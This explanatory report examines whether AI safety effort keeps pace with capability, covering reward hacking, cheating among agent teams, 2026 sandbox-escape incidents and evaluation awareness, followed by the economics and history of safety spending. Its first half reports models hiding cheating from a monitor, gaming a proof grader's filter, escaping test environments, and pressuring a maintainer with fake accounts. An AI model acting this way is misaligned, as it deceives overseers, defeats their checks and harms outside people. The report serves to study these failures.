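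Later remedies targeted the cheating directly. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a second model to read a coding agent's written reasoning, where the agent often discussed its plans to cheat. This detected cheating well. When they also made the detector part of the training reward, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Vaid cites more recent work in which researchers penalised only a model's final actions. This also led to concealed cheating, which carried over to tasks the model had not seen before.

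Researchers have had more success with the consequences of reward hacking. A model that learns to cheat in training can start behaving worse in unrelated ways. mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes a study that prevented this by adding one line to the training prompt, telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable. The researchers hypothesised that the model had learned from human text to associate cheating with general bad behaviour, and that the line broke this association. The blog's writer objected that "we have no fix" if the fix depends on the wording of a prompt.

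The fix seems only partly superficial. Telling a model that cheating is fine doesn't stop it from cheating, but the researchers had an explanation for the wider damage and based the fix on it. Whether the same instruction would work on a much more capable model is an open question.

It is also hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. *Countdown-Code*, a testbed presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, starts from the problem that the true quality of an answer is often impractical or impossible to compute. If developers had a reliable measure of quality, they could have trained on it in the first place. The testbed avoids this problem by using arithmetic puzzles, where the model can tamper with the checking program but anyone can verify the real answer, which is not possible for most commercial work.

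### Cheating among groups of agents

By 2026 companies were running teams of agents that read one another's work, and this created a new way for an old problem, cheating on tests, to arise. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

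When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When they saw a colleague's cheat marked as accepted in the team's shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These were ordinary released models whose developers had presumably tried to train them not to cheat. Their good behaviour when alone did not carry over to a setting where cheating appeared normal.

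Catching cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Telling agents in an added line that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

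Other interventions did better:

- When a note told agents outright that the test was broken, copying by the older GPT-4.1 fell from 86% to 44%, but copying by GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 95% to 81%.
- With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning from an honest teammate 12 did, and after two warnings 2 did.
- Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the cheat at all. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

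The Opus result is the study's best evidence for a real fix, since the cheat was plainly visible and the model did not use it. Vaid mentions separate work in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That would be a large change between two versions of Opus, but the settings differed, and Vaid warns that model rankings may depend on the setting.

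It is also unclear how far the habit persists. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had been shown an accepted cheat broke the rule again, against 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The 70% figure fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In simulated networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

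Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case without a planted cheat, in which agents worked on mathematical conjectures and a grader checked their proofs. The grader's filter blocked four commands an agent could use to cheat. One agent found that it could instead redefine what a theorem's symbols meant, so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. It saved the trick in its notes as a breakthrough. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

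A filter with four entries is a very clear case of patching. But exposure to a cheat may not fully explain how cheating spreads in incidents like this. In another case, agents shared exploits on a message board, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says they were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat. Vaid's agents saw the cheat without looking for it, because it was in the record they were working from, so the experiments may overstate how fast cheating spreads elsewhere.

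After ten years, reward hacking fits the optimists' view of how people notice problems much better than their view of how people solve them. It appeared early, in a harmless video game. Researchers recognised it at once and have worked on it ever since. They have fixed many instances, and in one recent model they may have removed much of the underlying tendency.

### The incidents of summer 2026

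More serious failures became public in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Within nine days, Anthropic had reported three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside organisations.

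This looks more like a fire alarm than Yudkowsky expected, at least among developers. But nobody noticed Anthropic's incidents until someone searched for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August while preparing files for outside evaluators. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

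The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the worst behaviour in its own tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

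Shah's early, survivable deception would look much like this incident, and the investigation that followed went deeper than a patch would require. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rewound the run to just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its work, adding facts that showed the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation where it could do no damage. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm someone, but even after sixteen it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

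So the model could give the right answer and then act against it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they couldn't check this without details of how Anthropic trained the model. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

Developers and testers responded quickly in some ways. AISI tightened its test environments and monitoring. These containment measures make the behaviour less dangerous but don't change the model's tendency to do it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 records that the company raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic released that model on 1 September.

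### From 39% to 3.1%

Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported fewer sandbox escapes in controlled tests, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gave the figures. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%.

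The twelvefold reduction within months matches what the optimists predicted. In December, however, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone.

A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test and is on its best behaviour, t the rate at which it breaks out in those scenarios, and u the rate in the rest. The measured rate is then

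measured rate = a·t + (1 − a)·u

Anthropic measured 3.1%. If suspicion makes no difference, t and u are both 3.1% and the improvement is real. At the other extreme, t is zero and every violation comes from cases where the model suspects nothing. With a at 96%, u would then be 3.1% ÷ 0.04, or about 78%. The measured rate fits both a model that almost never breaks out and one that usually does when it does not suspect it is being observed.

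The 96% is probably too high for this purpose, because it comes from a different test and a model can consider that it is being tested without acting any differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a narrower measure. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to estimate how often awareness of a test affected a real choice, and the estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 43% of audit transcripts. If a is 43%, u would be at most about 5.4%, still far below Mythos 5's 39%.

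The comparison between versions gives a similar range. Suppose Mythos 5 was aware of being tested in 35% of scenarios, Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1, and that this awareness always stopped it from breaking out. It must then have broken out in 60% of the other scenarios to reach 39% overall. If Mythos 5.2 broke out just as often when unaware, a rise in awareness to 43% would lower the measured rate only to 34%. A rise to 96% would lower it to 2.4%, and awareness would account for the whole improvement.

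On Anthropic's narrower measure, most of the fall looks genuine. Opus 5.5 supports this, since it scored almost as well with somewhat less awareness (36%). But cheema complains that Anthropic is unclear about how common the awareness was, and gives little or no estimate of how it changes behaviour, or in which direction. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they knew they were being watched. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness "may" explain part of Opus 5.5's improvement in their tests. The same doubt applies to its perfect score in Vaid's experiments, because a test that no correct program can pass is fairly easy to recognise as a trap.

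When developers reward good behaviour in test scenarios, the model can learn to leave outside credentials alone in general, or only in situations that resemble a test. Both lessons earn the same reward and produce the same 3.1%, so more runs of the same test would not tell them apart. To distinguish them, researchers have to keep the task the same but change whether the model treats it as a test, either by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion or by building a scenario that it treats as real work.

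Observing models in ordinary use would help, but it isn't a clean comparison either, because some models say they are in a simulation even when they are not, as Järviniemi and colleagues note. A model that always suspects a test might always behave, but it would be risky to rely on this. Mythos 5 decided that real people were part of a simulation and used that to justify attacking them. A suspicious model might also meet a situation that no tester could plausibly have staged, such as real control over a company's systems, and its behaviour matters most in those situations.

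Building convincing tests is getting harder as models improve. Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Some testers also told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

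## Economic theory and precedents for rising safety effort

Safety work takes money, computing power and time, so someone has to value it more than the other uses of those resources. Economists have a general reason to expect people to give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, because further consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If that holds for AI, safety effort should rise even if nobody becomes wiser or more altruistic.

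*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) applied the argument to threats to humanity's survival. Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist who supervised the work, later rewrote the model with Aschenbrenner. They call the result an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air. In *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner places humanity today on the rising side of the curve.

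### How the model works

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in a rewritten *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a single quantity for technology, A, which sets the most that people could consume and grows at a constant rate. Each year a planner, who stands in for the whole of society, lets people consume a share x of that maximum and gives up the rest for safety. The sacrifice could be a ban on a risky production method, or spending on detecting pandemics. Consumption is then

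C = A·x

The hazard rate δ is the chance of an existential catastrophe per year:

δ = k·A^α·x^β

Here k, α and β are positive constants. Better technology raises the hazard and restraint lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society could make itself steadily safer by holding its consumption fixed and putting every gain from new technology into safety. For AI, this assumes that safety work succeeds if people spend enough on it. The model therefore explains why resources would move into safety, but assumes that they produce working solutions.

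The planner wants people to have as much wellbeing as possible over time, and gives less weight to later years. Wellbeing in a year is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

where C = 1 is the level at which life is only just worth living, and γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 2, for example, the formula becomes u = 1 − 1/C. A society with C = 2 that gives up a tenth of its consumption for a year loses about 11% of that year's wellbeing. One with C = 20 loses about 0.6%.

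Suppose each society values its future at 50 years of present wellbeing. The poorer one should make the sacrifice only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.22 percentage points. For the richer one, a reduction of 0.012 points is enough.

While people are poor and the hazard is low, the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. Once sacrifices become worthwhile, the planner chooses x so that

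C^(1−γ) = β·δ·v

where v is the value of civilisation's future. The left side is what people gain from proportionally more consumption, and the right side is what they lose through the extra hazard it brings. If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as consumption grows. The value of the future doesn't shrink, so the hazard has to fall.

The same condition determines whether civilisation has any chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls so slowly that the yearly risks still add up to near-certain catastrophe. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a fixed level above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

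There is some evidence that societies have put more effort into safety over time, as predicted. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that three centuries ago people barely had the concept of a man-made existential catastrophe, so they spent nothing on preventing one. By 2020, according to Ord, they spent about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk, a figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a large underestimate of the relevant effort.

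### A slow curve

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative run starts in about 1949, with technology growing at 2% a year, and reaches a hazard of 0.1% a year today. The planner makes no sacrifices until around 2049, when the hazard is just under 0.2%. In the long run, consumption grows by only 0.8% a year because the planner diverts the rest of the growth to safety. The hazard then falls by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%.

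This is much too slow to help with a danger that many forecasters expect within decades. A commenter on leopold's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post where Aschenbrenner first shared the work, asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years. Another replied that different parameters, especially faster growth, could shorten the timescale to decades, but accepted that an AI catastrophe before then would prevent the long-term benefits.

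If AI raised growth from 2% to 20% a year, the hazard in the illustrative run would eventually halve every 17 years instead of every 170, but before the turning point it would rise by 20% a year. The planner can also change x overnight, while a real society has to train researchers and wait for experiments.

The 2019 version includes some of that delay, because scientists have to discover safety technologies before workers can use them. It also shows that if society always devotes the same share of its workers and scientists to safety, their number grows with the population, but the hazard still grows without limit if consumption raises it more strongly than safety work lowers it. An optimal plan can avoid this by moving a growing share of people into safety, unless the imbalance is too large. When consumption has the stronger effect, it is not reassuring for safety teams to grow at the same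 rate as the rest of the AI industry.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, add that growth can lower risk by speeding up technical solutions. They conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high. This assumes that some risky technology already exists, which makes stagnation dangerous too. The 2024 version includes a qualification that is important for AI, which is that faster progress can raise or lower the total risk if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. A company takes this kind of risk when it trains a system with unknown properties.

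### From one planner to many developers

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they describe the best policy for a single decision-maker. They claim only that growth brings forward safety effort to the extent that real policy balances consumption against safety, or eventually will. They also give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of technological progress. In that case, speeding up technology can lower the chance of long-term survival from a positive number to zero.

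They cite Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* as evidence that governments are far from the best policy. Shulman had criticised the first version more bluntly. A commenter under Aschenbrenner's post quoted him as writing that treating policy as one collective decision was "assuming away approximately all of the problem". He argued that a single planner would spend nothing on detonating nuclear weapons in war, so there would be no arsenals, and would have learned enough from SARS to stop Covid early. He explained that even the largest countries are a small part of the world, so each gets only a small part of the benefit from reducing a global risk. Countries may also spend on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are.

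The balance equation gives a rough estimate of this effect. If the people deciding counted only a tenth of v and everything else in the illustrative run stayed the same, they would start making sacrifices about 77 years later, and the hazard would peak at around 0.8% a year instead of just under 0.2%. A tenth is probably too high, since the United States has about 4% of the world's population and the owners of an AI company are a far smaller group. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly say that the curve should appear unless something such as lack of coordination prevents it.

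Shah expected self-interest to drive much of the increase in safety effort, since a company that caused extinction would not escape it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Each developer compares deploying first with letting a rival deploy first. If the catastrophe would harm everyone equally in both cases, it cancels out of the comparison, so making it worse does not deter anyone.

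If a developer expects a 20% chance of catastrophe whoever builds the system, its options differ only in the prize for winning, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice. If holding back would lower the chance to 15%, the size does matter. Shah's argument is therefore strongest for a developer with a large lead, whose restraint changes the total risk, and weakest for one of several developers that are about level.

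Greater danger could even reduce safety effort. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Growiec and Prettner found that people become more impatient as existential risk rises, and so invest less in projects that would lower the risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, the harm that falls on others, and the contest to arrive first. A planner for the whole world would have only impatience as a reason to race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of the contest, in which a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures anyway, though there is little evidence on how well these work in the long term.

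### How much Jones would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much people should pay to reduce the risk from AI, even if they care only about those alive today. He starts from Covid, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

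In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculated that the best level of spending was 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The average best level across 10 million simulations with different assumptions was 8.1%. In about a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that spending should be at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

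The percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. He values an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. Lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is therefore worth about 0.6 years of consumption per person, but paying 15.8% for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of consumption. The model appears to treat ten years of income as one unit while measuring the value of life in single years.

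If both are measured in years, the main case justifies no spending, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds roughly 2.4%. Jones also quotes a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected model gives spending of about 8% of GDP a year. Large spending is therefore justified only for someone who thinks the risk is several times higher than in Jones's main case.

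Jones's work is about how much people ought to spend, and he doesn't expect AI companies to spend that much unprompted. He told Gilson that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, since each reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing. Staying at home can't lower anyone's own risk of extinction from AI, but many people who stayed at home during Covid were protecting themselves and their families, so they didn't need a planner to tell them that caution was worthwhile.

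### Three dangers that people paid to reduce

The Y2K problem arose because many older programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that repairs would cost Americans about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001. Gartner, a research company, put the worldwide cost at $300–600 billion. Few serious failures followed, which fits Stefan Schubert's claim that forecasters underrate how people respond to danger.

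It is less clear how much of the Y2K spending was necessary. Italy, South Korea and some other countries prepared much less and also had few problems. But Y2K shows that companies will pay a great deal to avoid a failure that would hit their own business. Each company could repair its own systems without waiting for its rivals, and could test a repair by setting the clock forward.

Companies had a weaker incentive to replace chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s. It largely stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when regulation seemed likely again. The chemistry was no less worrying during the pause, but without regulation nobody would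 have to buy a more expensive substitute.

British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals the protocol controls, with roughly $4 billion in help for poorer countries. A UN-backed scientific panel expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

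Coordination was easier than for most global problems because the fix was cheap. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost Americans about $21 billion and benefit them by about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. By those figures, the United States would have gained even by acting alone. Shulman's objection is weaker when one country's share of the benefit is many times the cost.

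Covid vaccines are the best example of a very fast response. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December that year. Lalani and colleagues (BMJ, 2023) counted $31.9 billion of US public money for mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna made, including about $29 billion to buy doses. A modelling study in The Lancet Infectious Diseases estimated that Covid vaccines of all types prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year.

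Only $337 million of the US money came before the pandemic, but it paid for research over several decades. For example, scientists had already learned from earlier coronaviruses how to hold the spike protein in the shape that trains the immune system best. Governments could use money to speed up development in 2020 partly because much of the work that had to be done in sequence was finished. The later funding was almost a hundred times larger, but it would probably have achieved much less without the earlier research.

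### Two visible dangers with weak investment

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that bacteria could become resistant to it. Resistant infections directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019, according to a study in The Lancet. Yet the World Health Organization counted only 90 antibacterial drugs in clinical development in 2025, down from 97 two years earlier.

Companies know how to develop and test antibiotics, but they struggle to make money from them. Doctors hold a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, and this keeps sales low. Achaogen, an American company, won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April. England has tried to solve this by paying companies a fixed annual fee regardless of how much of the drug its hospitals use. The first two contracts, in 2022, were worth up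 to £10 million a year each, which is small compared with the roughly $1 billion per successful drug that a British government review recommended in 2016.

Pandemic preparedness is a harder case for the rising-effort assumption, because funding fell far short of proposals even after the clear warning of COVID-19. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and other defences. The next year it asked Congress for $88 billion, but Congress did not approve the package. A panel for the G20 group of large economies called for at least $15 billion a year in extra international funding, but the Pandemic Fund, which governments set up in 2022, raised only about $2 billion in its first phase. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA vaccines had been among the most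 successful products of the COVID-19 response.

The governments that spent tens of billions on vaccines in 2020 were reluctant to spend much smaller yearly sums preparing for the next pandemic. They bought doses during the emergency because voters wanted them immediately. Preparedness has no deadline, and a politician who pays for it may leave office before anyone benefits.

### What alignment has in common with these cases

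| Case | Known fix | Deadline | Paying customer | Clear test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Yes | 1 January 2000 | Owners of the systems | Set the clock forward |
| Ozone | Substitutes within reach | Set by treaty | Buyers, once rules restricted CFCs | Measure chemicals and ozone |
| Covid vaccines | Promising methods | Immediate emergency | Governments | Clinical trials |
| Antibiotic resistance | New drugs, for a time | None | Weak | Clinical trials |
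| Pandemic preparedness | Many partial measures | None | Weak | Limited before a pandemic |
| Alignment | No | Unknown | For some of the work | No, for the most dangerous systems |

The clearest difference between the three successes and the two disappointments is that the successes had a paying customer and a deadline. But these are only five cases, and they differ in many other ways. The DuPont case is better evidence that customers matter, because the company stopped and restarted the same research as the prospect of a market changed. The antibiotics case shows that a clear test and a familiar method aren't enough without a market.

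Developers can expect to earn money by fixing alignment problems that users notice. A business won't keep paying for a coding agent that deletes its files, for example. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models developers that sell AI to competing businesses, and finds that the nature of the competition strongly affects how much the developers invest in safety. But users have little reason to pay extra for a system that would also behave well if it had the chance to take over, because they can't observe the difference and most of the benefit would go to other people. Commercial demand may therefore fund a great deal of alignment research but underfund the work that matters most for preventing catastrophe.

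A treaty or law could create demand for alignment work, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFC substitutes, but it would still have to specify what companies must achieve. Regulators could check whether a factory had stopped making CFCs, whereas a capable AI system may recognise a safety test and behave well only during it. Alignment also has no fixed deadline, unlike the Y2K bug, so a company or government can always hope that dangerous systems are further away.

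The lack of a clear test also makes it hard to know how much effort would be enough. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. In Gan's main scenario, a company working at full speed would need 18 months to develop its most advanced system, and it can delay by at most 12 months because of a rival's progress. That leaves 30 months to make the system about 57 times safer. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, this would take at least 17 months with all of the company's computing power. If the research is half as productive, the same effort would take about 34 months and miss the deadline.

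## Growth in safety researchers and papers

Several people have counted AI safety researchers and their papers, though neither count measures how much the research reduces danger. Both counts have risen quickly since 2022, from very low starting points, but the measured rate depends heavily on how "safety researcher" and "safety paper" are defined.

### From 400 people to 1,100

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) estimated that about 400 full-time-equivalent people were working at organisations to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and governance. He added up estimates for each organisation, based on staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and direct questions to some employees. The total was rough, with a range of 140 to 761.

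McAleese also forecast that the number of technical researchers, which had been growing by 28% a year in his model, would reach 1,000 between 2028 and 2030. His reasons amount to the rising-effort assumption. AI would earn companies money they could spend on safety, safety work would seem more urgent as AI approached human level, and researchers would have more realistic systems to experiment on.

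Three years later he estimated the field's size again in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) and found about 1,100 people, 600 technical and 500 non-technical. His old model had implied only 484 technical researchers by then. His new model has technical headcount growing by 21% a year, which is slower but would still bring it above 1,000 in 2028. So far, a forecast that assumed rising effort has held up, at least for the number of people.

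Some of the increase comes from counting more widely. About 120 of the 500 non-technical staff work at organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, that existed in 2022 but weren't on the first list. McAleese counted 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The technical count, by contrast, became narrower in one respect, because the 2022 total included about 80 independent researchers and students and the 2025 list has almost none. The doubling of technical researchers is therefore better supported than the fivefold rise in non-technical staff.

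The 21% growth rate is less reliable than either headcount. McAleese applied each organisation's 2025 headcount to every year since its founding, so his data shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. An organisation that grew from one person to 40 adds nothing to the measured growth after its first year. The 21% therefore mostly reflects how often people founded new organisations. A commenter who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of work then, and growth from 30 to 604 in ten years would be about 35% a year.

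Another commenter estimated that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30–40% a year. By that estimate, safety research has roughly kept its share of researchers if it grew at 35% a year, but has fallen well behind if it grew at 21%. Over ten years, 21% growth gives less than a sevenfold rise, while 35% gives a twentyfold one.

### Who the headcounts miss

McAleese's figures for the leading companies look low. He estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, based partly on what each had published. In March 2026, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* compared company investment in safety roles to a rounding error. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

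Mentat counts roughly 200 of these people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The gap between the estimates of 15 and 200 for OpenAI is far larger than the growth of the whole field since 2022, and it probably comes mainly from different definitions. Olson's tally does not define a safety role, so it may include people who handle abusive content or write policy. The number of people working on alignment at OpenAI is probably between the two estimates, but nobody outside the company can say where.

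University researchers are even harder to count. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that many academics do safety research without calling it that, and that McAleese's count left out several Chinese groups. The researcher estimated that the centre itself had about 18 technical researchers, while McAleese had listed 10. Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions also raised his figures for past years, and inferred that he might still be undercounting by 50–100%. McAleese replied that the past figures had risen partly because he projected current headcounts backwards.

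No comparable count of the whole field exists for 2026, so the latest figure predates that summer's incidents and the public alarm that followed.

McAleese thought a field of this size could still succeed, because a few thousand focused people have solved major technical problems before. His example was the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers. But geneticists already knew how to sequence DNA when that project began, so they could divide most of the work among laboratories. Alignment researchers don't have a method that lets them divide their work this way.

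### Papers at the main conferences

The number of safety papers has grown much faster than the number of safety researchers. In 2026 a team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. Based on each paper's title and abstract, the model assigned it one of four labels: AI safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

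| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences more than quadrupled in size between 2019 and 2025, so safety papers' share of the total is a better guide than the hundredfold rise in their number. Safety research still grew much faster than the field as a whole.

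Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese's count of technical safety researchers doubled, while the number of safety papers rose fifteenfold. He had expected the two to grow at about the same rate. Most of the new papers must come from people he didn't count, unless the classifier has become more likely to label a paper as safety research.

Changes in vocabulary may explain some of the measured rise in safety papers. An author who described a model as more reliable in 2019 might now call it safer or better aligned, and a classifier that reads only the abstract could count the second paper but not the first. The classifier labelled only 9 of 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety, so it seldom mislabels ordinary machine learning as safety research. But the team acknowledges that the line between safety and neighbouring subjects, such as preventing false statements, is fuzzy. Nobody has worked out how much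 of the rise the change in vocabulary explains.

Secrecy at AI companies also inflates the share. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classified three companies' publications by title and found safety's share falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Commenters pointed out that Finke had missed a separate blog where Anthropic posts much of its alignment work. They also said that leading companies rarely publish research that would improve their best models, though many will publish safety work. If companies keep more of their capability research private each year, safety's share of conference papers can rise even if nobody does more safety research.

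Other omissions instead cause counts to understate the amount of safety research. Much of it appears only as preprints, company reports or blog posts. For example, Anthropic and AISI published reports on their investigations of Mythos 5 within months of the incident, and a count of conference papers would exclude them.

### Why papers multiplied after 2023

Safety papers increased most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 101 to 370, and their share nearly tripled. Authors submitted papers for the 2024 conferences between September 2023 and May 2024, so much of the research dates from the first year or so after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The increase followed the release about as quickly as academic publishing allows. Someone who expects effort to follow capability would have predicted this.

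But public alarm about AI also rose sharply in 2023, just as researchers with modest budgets became able to experiment on capable chatbots, or to download a model such as Meta's Llama 2 and examine its internals. Some of the new authors may have been worried, and others may simply have found a good subject that had become cheap to study.

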